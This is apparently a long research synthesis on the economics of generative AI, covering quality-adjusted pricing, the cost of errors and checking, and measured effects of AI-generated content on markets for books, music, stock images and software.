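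Mahmood turns this comparison into a rule in *Pricing and Competition for Generative AI* (2024). Suppose a user keeps trying until the result is satisfactory, and every attempt has the same chance of success. A model that charges p per attempt and succeeds with probability V then costs p/V per satisfactory result, on average. The user prefers it to a rival with price q and success rate W if:

p/V ≤ q/W

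A model that is twice as likely to succeed as another is worth at most twice the price, because the user could make twice as many attempts with the weaker model. This rule can also compare a model with a person, if the person's price is the cost of their time. But it assumes that users recognise every failure without spending time or money on checking.

Competition can also mean that a developer earns nothing from better quality. Mahmood analyses two companies that release rival models one after the other. The second can always set a price that wins at least one kind of task, while the first may earn nothing if the tasks are similar enough. A developer's revenue is therefore a poor measure of what buyers gain.

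### Prices adjusted for quality

Economists can estimate how much cheaper a given level of quality has become across a whole market. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) did this in two ways, using the prices companies posted for text and code models between January 2025 and July 2026.

A matched-model index follows the price of each model from month to month. Suppose a model costs $10 all year, and in June its developer releases a much stronger one, also for $10. No existing price has changed, so the index stays flat, although customers now get more for their money. A hedonic index corrects for this by estimating how prices depend on quality:

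log(price) = constant + b × capability + month effect

The capability score combines results from many benchmarks, and b measures how much more the stronger models cost. The month effect shows how the price of a model of a given capability has changed over time.

The matched-model index fell by 7% a year and the hedonic index by about 40%. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole quality-adjusted fall came from stronger models entering at similar prices. Half of that fall came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The hedonic index did not fall between January and July 2026.

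A 40% fall means the same capability became about 1.7 times cheaper in a year, which is far less than Epoch AI's very rough estimate of 5 to 10 times. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed benchmark score, while Zhu averages over everything on sale. A buyer who always switches to the best bargain will therefore save much more than the index indicates.

The hedonic estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale showed signs that some models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the calculation it reduced the yearly price fall from 59% to 32%. The price estimate changed more than the ranking because it depends on how far apart the models are, not only on their order.

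Zhu could not establish that completed tasks had become cheaper at constant quality, but the test was weak because it applied a single measurement of token use from summer 2026 to all earlier months. The index also doesn't measure consumer surplus, since posted prices don't show how much more buyers would have paid.

### Content that is better and content that is right

A capability score measures quality by degree, which suits some content much better than other content. In *Are better models better?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) shows pictures that four versions of the image generator Midjourney made from the same prompt. Each looks better than the last, and none is wrong. But a number in a contract is either right or wrong, and one that is nearly right may be useless.

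Evans asked ChatGPT how many elevator operators worked in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. ChatGPT gave a wrong number, then a different wrong number with a link to the correct document. It still failed when he supplied the document and explained where to look. He complained mainly that he could discover the mistake only by looking up the number himself, which was the work he had hoped to avoid. A model somewhat more likely to be right would not have helped him, because he would still have had to check.

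Mistakes matter much less when a buyer can see and fix them. Someone who asks for a draft email or ideas for dinner can spot a bad suggestion at once. Evans argues that this is why generative AI succeeded early in marketing, where a company knows its own product, and in software, where programmers can test the code.

Evans's failed search is nearly two years old, and models make false statements less often now. His argument still applies wherever a buyer can't tell which answers are wrong. He allows that models might become right 99.99% of the time, and that it might not matter then whether they understand the question.

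Many products combine both kinds of quality. The writing in a news article can be better or worse, but the names and dates are either right or wrong. A novelist may pay extra for a new model that writes more gracefully but makes as many factual mistakes as the old one, while an accountant has little reason to.

### The cost of a right answer

For content that is right or wrong, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, calculate the average cost of getting one correct answer:

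cost-of-pass = C / R

The average cost of a correct answer is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer costs 40 cents on average. The paper calculates this separately for every problem and compares it with the cost of hiring an expert. It assumes that the expert is always right and costs about 2 cents for adding two small numbers, $20 for a problem from the AIME mathematics contest and $58 for a graduate-level science question.

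The AIME results show why it matters to calculate the cost for each problem separately. GPT-4o cost about 1 cent per attempt and was right 15% of the time. Dividing those averages gives roughly 7 cents per correct answer, a tenth of the figure for the reasoning model o1. But GPT-4o failed most of the problems on every attempt, so an expert had to solve them. With an expert available, the average problem cost $14.01 using GPT-4o, $2.85 using o1, and $2.03 using o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model.

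Between May 2024 and February 2025, new models quickly lowered the cost of getting a correct answer from the best available option. The part of the cost that was still falling halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME. On simpler arithmetic and knowledge questions, the cost dropped sharply and then levelled off. Running a model three or four times and taking the most common answer never reduced the cost of a correct one.

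The same calculation covered 16 customer-service tasks for airlines and shops. A human agent cost $2.06 per task. The best combination of models and people cost $1.22 when only GPT-4o was available and $0.73 once all the models had been released, so the several models released after GPT-4o together saved another 49 cents per task.

The basic cost-of-pass formula leaves out the cost of checking answers, a serious weakness that Erol and colleagues demonstrate themselves. They instructed a small model to guess at random on the multiple-choice science questions, and its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best real option. The guesser is useless, because someone still has to find out which guesses are right.

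### Pricing mistakes, delays and refusals

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, include the cost of mistakes. They add up everything that an answer costs its user:

total cost = C + (price of delay × waiting time) + (price of error × chance of error) + (price of abstention × chance of abstention)

C is again the cost of running the model. The price of error is the amount a user would pay to avoid one mistake. The price of abstention is the amount the user would pay to avoid getting no answer, for instance because a person would otherwise have to do the work.

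They estimate the cost of a misdiagnosis from malpractice claims. A claim costs about $500,000, and on their assumptions about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a claim, so the expected cost is $333 per error. (They also give a rounder figure of about $1,000.) This is the cost to the doctor or hospital. The harm to the patient could be far greater, and the patient might pay much more to avoid it.

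Zellinger and Thomson then tested three reasoning models and three ordinary ones on hard mathematics problems. The reasoning models made far fewer mistakes but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. If waiting cost nothing, they were still the better choice once a mistake cost more than somewhere between 1 and 20 cents (the paper gives both figures). If waiting cost $5 a minute, that threshold rose to about $10. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies automating meaningful work should usually buy the most capable model, because errors cost them much more than computing does.

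A cheaper arrangement is a cascade, in which a small model answers first and passes the question to a large one if it is unsure. Using the large model alone was usually better once a mistake cost more than 10 cents. The exception was a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B, which answered worse than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B but was much better at judging whether its own answers were correct. Its cascade remained the better choice in most cases even when a mistake cost $10,000, although the same model also graded all the answers, which may have made its results look slightly better. A model can therefore become more valuable by getting better at recognising its mistakes, even if it makes just as many.

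A model that recognises a likely mistake can also decline to answer. This makes sense when the chance of an error times its price exceeds the price of abstaining. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) let the small models in a cascade decline questions without passing them on to larger ones. On average, abstentions rose by 4.1%, while costs fell by 13% and errors by 5%.

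### A worked example

Companies that sell AI now recommend similar accounting. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) advises finance chiefs to divide the full cost of a workflow, including employees' time, review, retries and rework, by the number of tasks done well enough. The method is sound, though OpenAI has an interest in showing that an expensive model can be the cheaper choice.

Suppose a company needs documents that are either right or wrong. A generated draft costs $1, and an employee's check costs $20. If the check finds an error, a person writes a replacement for $60. An error that nobody notices costs $1,000. Assume that checks catch every error and that the person makes none. If a share e of the drafts contain an error, the average costs per document are:

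with a check: $1 + $20 + $60 × e

without a check: $1 + $1,000 × e

| Drafts with an error | Cost with a check | Cost without a check |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $33.00 | $201 |
| 10% | $27.00 | $101 |
| 5% | $24.00 | $51 |
| 2% | $22.20 | $21 |
| 1% | $21.60 | $11 |
| 0.2% | $21.12 | $3 |

Halving the error rate from 20% to 10% cuts the cost of a checked document from $33 to $27. If the company checks every document, the cost can't fall below $21, even with a perfect model. Once the error rate falls below about 2.1% (20/940), checking costs more than it saves. Cutting the error rate tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%, then lowers the cost of an unchecked document from $21 to $3.

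The value of removing one percentage point of errors depends on the error rate. A person could write each document for $60, so drafts that have errors more than 65% of the time are worthless to the company, and an improvement from 90% to 70% saves nothing. Each point removed saves 60 cents per document between 65% and 2.1%, and $10 per document below 2.1%.

Improvements by the same factor can therefore have very different values. If errors in the company's drafts fell 2.9-fold, from 12.2% to 4.2%, as false statements did on OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra, the company would save $4.80 per document. If each of the next four generations cut errors 2.9-fold again, they would save about another $8, $9.50, $3.30 and $1.10 per document, respectively. The first two of those four generations would be the most valuable.

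Cost-of-pass hardly changes during the most valuable stage of improvement. When errors fall from 2% to 0.2%, it drops only from $1.02 to $1.00, and Mahmood's rule implies that the better draft is worth about 2% more. But if the old draft sells for $1, the company would pay up to $19 for the better one, because it avoids $18 of expected losses. Both formulas miss this benefit because they assume that the buyer notices failures for free.

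Replacing a failed draft with one written by a person is a cautious assumption. If a second draft were as likely to succeed as the first, the company could keep generating and checking drafts until one passed. At a 20% error rate, that would cost about $26 per document instead of $33. But models often fail repeatedly on the same problem, as GPT-4o did on AIME.

Real checks also miss some errors. If a check catches only 90% of them, a checked document costs about $52 at a 20% error rate and $36 at 10%. Halving the error rate then saves $15, instead of $6 with a perfect check, because the check would have missed some of the avoided errors, at $1,000 each. The error rate below which checking costs more than it saves rises only slightly, from 2.1% to 2.4%.

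### Why value can jump at a threshold

The error rate below which checking no longer saves money depends mainly on the cost of an unnoticed error. In the example, this threshold is 20/(L − 60), where L is that cost in dollars. If an error costs $100, the company can skip checks once fewer than half the drafts are wrong. At $10,000 the threshold is 0.2%, and at $100,000 it is 0.02%. A single new model may therefore be a game changer for product descriptions but make little difference to contracts. Gains across a whole economy would probably look smoother than they do to any one buyer, because different kinds of work reach their thresholds at different times.

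A buyer also has to know that the error rate is low enough. If the company checked 150 documents and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%. At $20 a check, that would cost $3,000. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% would take 1,500 error-free documents and $30,000, and the company might have to start again when it changes models. These costs can delay the benefit of a better model, especially for small buyers.

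People who work with AI face a similar choice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who combines their own judgement with AI advice but treats that advice as fresh evidence, even where it overlaps with what they already know. Weak AI can then make the person's decisions worse. As AI improves, the two often work best together over a middle range of AI ability, and above that range the AI does better alone. If the person's knowledge and the AI's overlap heavily, the middle range disappears, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. This theoretical result doesn't establish how wide the middle range is in any real job.

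Longer jobs add another threshold. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a workflow in which AI can do several neighbouring steps before a person checks the result. Better AI helps only once it makes a longer chain worthwhile. If each of five steps goes wrong 10% of the time, the whole chain is right only 59% of the time, so it may be better to check every step. If each step goes wrong 2% of the time, the chain is right 90% of the time, and a single check at the end may be enough, saving the company four checks out of five.

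### Markets where the best takes most of the sales

A small improvement can also be worth a lot if it makes a product the best in its market. The economist Sherwin Rosen argued in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) that small differences in talent can lead to enormous differences in earnings. In music, for example, one recording can serve millions of listeners at almost no extra cost, and hearing several mediocre singers doesn't make up for missing a great one.

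Suppose every reader has time for one thriller and they all agree on which is best. The best thriller then gets all the sales, however small its lead. If a language model improves a manuscript from tenth best to second best, the manuscript still sells no copies until a further improvement makes it the best. Real readers disagree and read more than one book, so the effect is weaker in practice.

If all writers use the same improved model, their manuscripts may all get better without changing rank. Readers gain because the best thriller is better than before, but writers as a group may earn no more, even if the improvement is large.

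*Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) reviews the debate over whether talent explains stardom and finds no consensus among economists. If people mainly want to read what their friends are reading, an early lead could matter more than quality. *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* (Perri, 2012) shows that a few sellers can dominate a market even without the conditions Rosen described, and that small differences in quality may not produce large differences in earnings. Sales of generated books and songs are therefore better evidence than the theory alone.

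### Work that one weak part can spoil

Some products lose most of their value if any part of them is bad. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named this kind of production after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, each task has a quality q between 0 and 1, the share of the product's value that survives that task on average. Leaving out capital, the expected value of the product is:

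full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Because the qualities multiply, improving one part is worth more when the other parts are good. Suppose a report worth $1,000 has ten parts, one of which comes from AI. If people do the other nine at a quality of 0.99, raising the quality of the AI's part from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about $91. If they do the other nine at 0.8, the same improvement adds only about $13. The best teams may therefore gain most from better models.

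Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre copywriters can't do the job of one good one. This matters for generated content because models can produce so much of it. A thousand weak drafts don't add up to a good one. They can help someone who can pick out the best of them, but that person still has to check them.

In a version of the model where work is done in stages, late mistakes do more damage because they ruin all the earlier work, so the most skilled workers do the last stages. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted much of the figure, and he added the face and hands. The same reasoning favours having AI write first drafts and people write the final version, until AI is reliable enough to do that too.

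*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks. The worker can then spend more time on the remaining tasks and do them better, so automating one task changes the value of automating the others. Companies may need to automate several tasks at once for automation to be profitable, and adoption can come in sudden steps even if AI improves smoothly.

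Much depends on how common this kind of work is. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* says that most real-world production is plausibly like this, and gives the example of a cook, who has to follow the whole recipe. The economist Garett Jones adds a "foolproof" sector to Kremer's model, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent one. Sorting customer comments by topic may be foolproof work, since a few mistakes hardly affect the totals. For such work, a cheap, mediocre model is nearly as useful as a better one, and an improvement adds value only in proportion to the extra work the model does correctly.

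### When models are good enough

For many uses, further gains in quality may soon be worth very little, if they aren't already. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, compares language models with airliners. When Boeing developed the 747 in the 1960s, planes had been getting faster for years, and the company considered a supersonic airliner more important. Sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747. A supersonic plane could halve Atlantic crossing times, but passengers didn't value that enough to cover its much higher cost.

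Doubling the speed therefore did not change how most people travel. Raffel suspects the same will happen with many uses of language models. Someone who wants a taco recipe doesn't need a model that can solve open math problems. He also cites a programmer who asked Anthropic's Fable to fix a small display bug. Fable built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. A weaker model with suitable tools might have done the job at lower cost.

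The worked example leads to the same conclusion for buyers who lose $1,000 per error. Once the error rate falls to 0.2%, an unchecked document costs $3, and a perfect model would save only another $2. The café owner with a logo she likes may not pay anything for a better one. As Mowshowitz found with Claude Fable 5.2, people whose requests an older model already handles well hardly notice the difference when they use a newer one.

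The argument is much weaker when mistakes are expensive. At an error rate of 0.2%, a buyer who would lose $100,000 per error still has to check every document, and would save nearly $20 on each if checking became unnecessary. The argument also assumes that people will keep using AI for the same things. Evans points out that important new technologies often start out worse at the old job and succeed by doing something else. Boeing's customers wanted the same journey in less time, but a better model may be able to do work that nobody would have given to the last one.

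Competition can also raise the standard. An advertisement that looked impressive last year may look poor once every rival has a better one, and where the best product takes most of the sales, even a slightly worse one sells far less. Companies may therefore keep paying for improvements that their customers would hardly miss if no company offered them.

Posted prices offer some evidence that the premium for extra capability has shrunk. In Zhu's data, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much in the year to early 2025, but 1.9 times as much in the year to July 2026. In a more conservative estimate, the multiple fell from 2.2 to 1.6. This may be because more buyers found the cheaper models good enough, but stronger competition among the best models could also explain it.

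## What has generated content added to the markets for books, music and software?

Generative AI has multiplied the amount of content for sale, but buyers' gains have been much smaller than the increase in volume. Monthly ebook releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and late 2025, while the value readers got from new books, beyond what they paid, rose by perhaps 7%. On the music service Deezer, AI-generated music makes up more than half of new tracks on peak days but at most 3% of streams. The gain was much larger in one stock-image marketplace, where sales rose 82%, partly at the expense of artists who don't use AI. Programmers produce far more code but release only somewhat more software.

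### Three times as many books

The best evidence on books comes from *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), which used Amazon's search page to count the English-language ebooks released there from 2020 to 2025, about ten million. Releases held steady at around 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Practical non-fiction grew fastest. From the busiest month of 2022 to the busiest month of 2025, releases grew 9.1-fold for travel books and 5.3-fold for self-help, but only 1.3-fold for literature and fiction.

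Reimers and Waldfogel checked how much of this came from AI by running the first 1,000 words of each of about 48,000 randomly chosen books through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Almost no books contained detectable AI text before 2023. The share rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025. The timing fits the growth in releases. Once releases had tripled, two-thirds of new titles would contain AI text if AI accounted for all the extra books.

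Amazon doesn't publish sales figures for each book, so the economists counted reader ratings, which closely track sales. Older books have had longer to collect ratings, so they estimated how many each book would have six years after release. AI books received 61% fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month. Their average star rating was also lower, at 4.22 compared with 4.46. Average readership fell because AI books made up a growing share of the total, while human-written books kept about the same readership throughout.

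Readers can have better books to choose from even when the average book gets worse. Suppose 1,000 books used to come out each month and now 3,000 do, and most of the extra books are poor. The typical book is worse, but the 500th-best may be better than the old 500th-best, because a few of the extra 2,000 are decent. Amazon's data show this pattern. Where releases grew faster, books outside the top 200 in their category and month had more readers than the books that used to hold those ranks. The top 200 showed no measurable change.

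### From sales to consumer surplus

Reimers and Waldfogel used a demand model to estimate what the extra books were worth to readers. In the model, people choose among all the new books or buy none of them, and higher sales mean that a book appeals more to readers at its price. The economists then removed the AI books from the model and calculated how much worse off readers would be. Someone who had picked an AI book would move to their next choice and lose only the difference in value between the two.

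The size of that loss depends on how readily readers swap one book for another. The model expresses this with a number, σ, between 0 and 1. Near 1, almost any other book would do just as well, so losing the AI books hardly matters. The economists used 0.443, an estimate from their earlier research. If that year's new books make up only a small part of everything people could choose, the calculation reduces to:

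surplus with AI books / surplus without them = (1 / (1 − f))^(1 − σ)

Here f is the AI books' share of sales of new books. If f is 12%, the ratio is 1.136^0.557, or about 1.07, so the AI books add about 7% to readers' surplus. They would add about 10% if σ were 0.25, and about 3% if it were 0.75.

The table gives the gains reported in the paper's May 2026 version, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, and the share of sales that the formula implies for each gain.

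| Year of release | New titles with detected AI text, level reached during the year | Implied share of sales | Gain in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 45% | 6% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | Over 60% | 12% | 7.2% |

The 7% is a rough figure. In the current abstract, Reimers and Waldfogel no longer give a number and write that AI books raised surplus "only modestly". In January, before they had used AI detection, they estimated that language models could eventually raise readers' surplus by a quarter to a half. Such a large drop within months shows that the estimate depends heavily on the method.

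Surplus rose because more books were released, even though their average quality fell. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), which summarises an earlier version of the paper, reports that the drop in quality would have cut surplus by 13% if the number of books had stayed the same. With the growth in releases, surplus rose by about 5%.

The model also leaves out the time readers spend sorting through bad books, while counting every additional book as a gain, however tiny. If searching has become much more tiresome, the true gain is smaller than the model's estimate.

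### Who uses AI, and is the gap closing?

Much of the difference between AI books and human-written ones comes from who writes them. Reimers and Waldfogel collected every release since 2008 in eight narrow categories, such as fantasy, economics and US travel, which let them follow authors over time. More than 40% of books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of books by returning authors. Returning authors who had been more successful used it less.

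The economists then compared books by the same author with and without AI. In 2023, AI books in these categories had 89% fewer ratings than other books, but an author's AI books had only about 35% fewer than the same author's other books. So more than half of the gap comes from which authors choose to use AI, and the rest comes from using it.

It is less clear whether the gap is closing. In the May version, the overall gap shrank from 89% fewer ratings in 2023 to 78% fewer in 2025, and the penalty for the same author shrank too. Authors' experience with AI didn't explain the change, so the economists credited better models. The current abstract no longer includes the claim that the gap is shrinking, though it still attributes most of the gap to author selection.

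Detection adds another uncertainty. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of how reviewers voice suspicions about authorship, notes that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how a text was produced. If a skilled author rewrites an AI draft so thoroughly that a detector misses it, the book is counted as human-written and its success isn't attributed to AI.

### AI novels that sell

AI books can sell poorly on average and still earn a lot of money. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran each novel's full text through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and matched the books to daily Amazon sales from a large publisher's records. They excluded books that had hardly sold.

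Novels with substantial AI text (Pangram flagged more than a quarter of the book) made up 20% of titles and 12.1% of sales. They sold about half as many copies per title as novels with no detected AI text, but their share of sales rose from near zero in early 2023 to roughly 20% by the second quarter of 2026. By the end of that period, they made up 31% of new entries in each genre's top 25, counting only novels in the sample. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's commission. None of the novels carried a disclosure about whether it contained AI text.

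Other producers rely on volume. The paper cites reports that an author using the name Coral Hart released over 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies. That is about 250 copies per novel, which would rarely earn enough to justify the months it takes to write one by hand.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that this surge in new books dilutes the market, because readers' money and attention don't grow as fast as the number of books. Some of their evidence is weak. They report that the number of novels with sales in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold, but their sample contains only books released since January 2023. It therefore had very few books at first, and both numbers would have grown quickly even without AI.

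A better test is how much each new novel earned from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale. For novels without AI text, these earnings fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. They rose by 35% in the eighth, which combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, and where AI text appeared latest and was least common. That pattern fits dilution, but it depends on one genre, and a fashion for fantasy novels would produce the same result.

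Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI had not displaced established authors, who have released more books since 2024 and kept up their output without AI. This finding about output and the one about earnings per book can both be true, because authors may keep writing for some time after those earnings start to fall.

### Images: a bigger market and fewer human artists

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists license. The marketplace began accepting AI images in December 2022 if artists labelled them. For legal reasons, it excluded them from some subjects, such as those involving brand names. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare subjects that allowed AI images with similar ones that didn't. The marketplace charges the same price for every image, so price cuts can't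 explain the results.

The latest version of *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) estimates that allowing AI images raised the number of new images by 136% and total sales by 82%. Sales of non-AI images fell by 28%, and the number of active artists who didn't use AI fell by 29%. A quality measure based on the images themselves rose by 10%. The 2025 version estimated increases of 78% in new images and 39% in sales, so the size of these effects is less certain than their direction.

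These figures give a rough estimate of how many sales AI images replaced and how many they added. For every 100 images the marketplace sold before the change, it sold 182 afterwards, 110 of them made with AI and 72 without. About 28 of the AI images replaced human artists' images, and the other 82 were additional sales. On this estimate, AI images made up 60% of sales in the subjects that allowed them, which is a game changer for artists who work in those subjects.

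AI-generated content suits buyers of stock images better than readers of novels. A journalist who needs a picture of a woman filling up a car is more likely to find a close match in a larger catalogue, and can judge each candidate at a glance. The journalist also prefers a picture that nobody has used before, and will need another one tomorrow. A reader needs hours to finish a novel and may discover only halfway through that it isn't good.

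AI seems to have taken attention from human artists where people look at pictures for pleasure. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, after the launch of a prominent image generator. Illustrators who didn't adopt AI as a main tool uploaded less, and their posts attracted less attention. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs a consistent style from one picture to the next. Illustrators cut back most if they drew characters that AI users favoured, such as those from Pokémon. Illustrators more exposed to AI images began to draw a wider range of subjects.

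### Music: half the uploads, little of the listening

Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Clubic's *Marre de la musique générée par IA ?* (2026). These tracks made up only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, faked to collect royalties, compared with 8% across Deezer's whole catalogue, according to CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026). If the 85% still applied, genuine listening to AI tracks would be just 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

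Comparing AI music's half of uploads with its 1–3% of streams makes it look less popular than it is. Uploads are new tracks, while streams include decades of hits, and most new songs by people also find few listeners. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer has kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations, which further limits their streams.

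Other services may therefore be a better guide to what people would choose. Among more than 53,000 subscribers who joined Deezer from other services in October, 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library, according to The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*. One track in a library of hundreds is enough to be counted, but the figure still shows that AI music reaches ordinary listeners, often without their knowledge. In a survey for Deezer, 74% of people who use streaming services believed they had no AI music in their playlists.

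Sound quality doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In another part of the survey, described by Clubic, 9,000 people heard two AI tracks and one real one, and 97% failed to tell them apart. That figure probably exaggerates the similarity, since anyone guessing which of the three tracks was real would be right a third of the time. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says people replay AI songs they like as they would any other but feel much less attached to the artists. That attachment helps sell concert tickets and the next album, and a better-sounding model may not create it.

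### Software: more code, somewhat more programs

Software shows a similar gap between what people produce and what others use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the additional code was not simply worse. But developers told to double their output can also raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, so useful output may have grown by less.

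Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

The bottleneck formula for research speed-ups can produce the same gap. If writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, releases rise by 30%. The 36% is an assumption chosen to fit. With that share, even a model that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only 56%, unless it also helped decide what to build, test it and review it.

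Those bottlenecks don't explain the slow growth in downloads, because a finished program has already passed them. People may have little use for the new programs or may never come across them. Download counts also exclude code that companies write for their own use, which may provide much of the benefit.

### Why has so much content added so little?

The explanations imply different gains from better models. If quality is the problem, a better model should add a lot of value. If people have no time for more content, even an excellent model will mostly change whose work they choose.

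Limited attention explains a good deal about the markets for books and music. People can't read three times as many novels just because three times as many exist, and where the best products take most of the sales, new ones have to displace old favourites. But limited attention doesn't explain why AI novels sell half as many copies as the human-written ones that compete for the same readers, or why the image marketplace grew by 82%.

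Selection explains more than half of the gap in books, but AI is partly responsible for that selection because it lets people publish who could not have finished a book without it. Many of them know little about writing. Their books should improve most as models improve, since the model does most of the writing. In contrast, people who commit fraud by uploading songs for fake listeners to play don't need a better model.

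Substitution, in which AI content replaces other content, is clearest in images, where it accounted for about a quarter of AI image sales by the rough estimate above. A buyer who picks an AI image over a human artist's gains only to the extent that the AI image suits them better, so sales of AI content overstate what buyers gain. Substitution could also hurt buyers in the long run if fewer people make original work.

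### Has AI writing become any better?

The most pessimistic view comes from The Intrinsic Perspective's *Bits In, Bits Out*, which argues that GPT-3 was already very good at short passages in 2020 and that the best AI writing has barely advanced since. According to the essay, nothing in literature compares with the move that astonished experts when AlphaGo played the board game Go. The essay describes a children's book by Anthropic's latest model at the time, which ended with the moral "You shine by being yourself". It concludes that language models are tools that make people faster but supply no insight of their own.

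The book data support part of this. In the January version of Reimers and Waldfogel's paper, which the essay cites, the top 100 books in each category and month had not improved. The same was true of the top 200 in the May version. If models could write outstanding books, some should have appeared in those groups.

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of a book consists of rare phrases that also appear in a handful of earlier books but nowhere in a huge sample of the web. The share was 41.6% for bestselling novels with substantial AI text, 37.2% for self-published bestsellers without any, and 19.1% for books that had won or been nominated for literary awards. By this measure, successful AI novels are much closer to popular genre fiction than to prize-winning literature, though originality of phrasing is only one part of literary quality.

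Other evidence counts against the claim that nothing has changed. The essay itself says GPT-3 was good only in short stretches, when its text stayed coherent. Novels with substantial AI text now reach the top 25 of their genres and sell tens of thousands of copies. In the May data, AI books released in 2025 also had larger readerships than those released in 2023, and the penalty for authors who used AI was smaller. More books and better authors account for some of this, but probably not all. Models seem to have improved a lot at writing long, readable stories, but much less, if at all, at writing exceptional ones.

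The essay also predicts that every other subject will follow the same pattern as writing, and that the 100 best mathematics papers of 2030 won't look spectacularly different from those of 2020. The mathematics prediction has already failed, since AI agents have proved major theorems. Stagnation at the top of the book market is therefore weak evidence about fields where a computer can check the answers.

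### Content that never reaches a market

Sales figures also miss what people generate for themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot for a travel plan or an exercise routine may no longer buy a book on the subject. Miller's Book Review's *Books Will Never Die* (2026) reports that US print sales of adult non-fiction fell 5.8% in the first half of 2026, while total print sales stayed roughly flat. Self-help sales fell 26.3% in the first quarter. The bestselling author Tim Ferriss, whose US print sales are on course to fall to a fifth of their 2022 level, blames language models that give faster, cheaper and more personal advice. The article accepts this explanation only in part, because Ferriss's older books would be selling fewer copies anyway.

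If Ferriss is right, some lost book sales reflect a gain for readers. A person who would have paid $15 for a book but gets equally good advice from a chatbot at no extra cost is $15 better off, yet the book market shows only a lost sale. Self-help is also among the categories where AI has increased the number of new titles most, so its authors face more competitors just as some of their readers stop buying books. Most of the value that better models create by giving practical advice may therefore fall outside the markets economists have measured so far.

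## Do better models make professional work more productive?

Newer models help professionals work faster, but the improvement is gradual. In an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, each year of model progress cut the time a task took by about 8%. Models have improved much faster at doing whole jobs without a person. The best score on a test of real freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, although in November 2026 no model did any task as well as Epoch AI expects of its own staff. Handing over a whole job can save far more time than getting help with it, but only if the model succeeds often enough to save more time than people spend describing the job and checking the result.

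### Translators with weaker and stronger models

Most experiments on AI at work compare people who have a model with people who don't, which shows whether AI helps but not how much a better model adds. To measure this, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) gave professional translators models of different strengths. Merali recruited 300 translators on two freelance platforms to work from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each did one translation unaided as a measure of skill, then five more, either without AI or with one of 13 language models, assigned at random.

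The 1,800 tasks were short extracts from business, academic and literary texts that took about ten minutes each. Translators earned $10 for the whole set, plus $2 for every text that scored at least 6 out of 7 from three experienced colleagues, so they had a reason to work fast and well.

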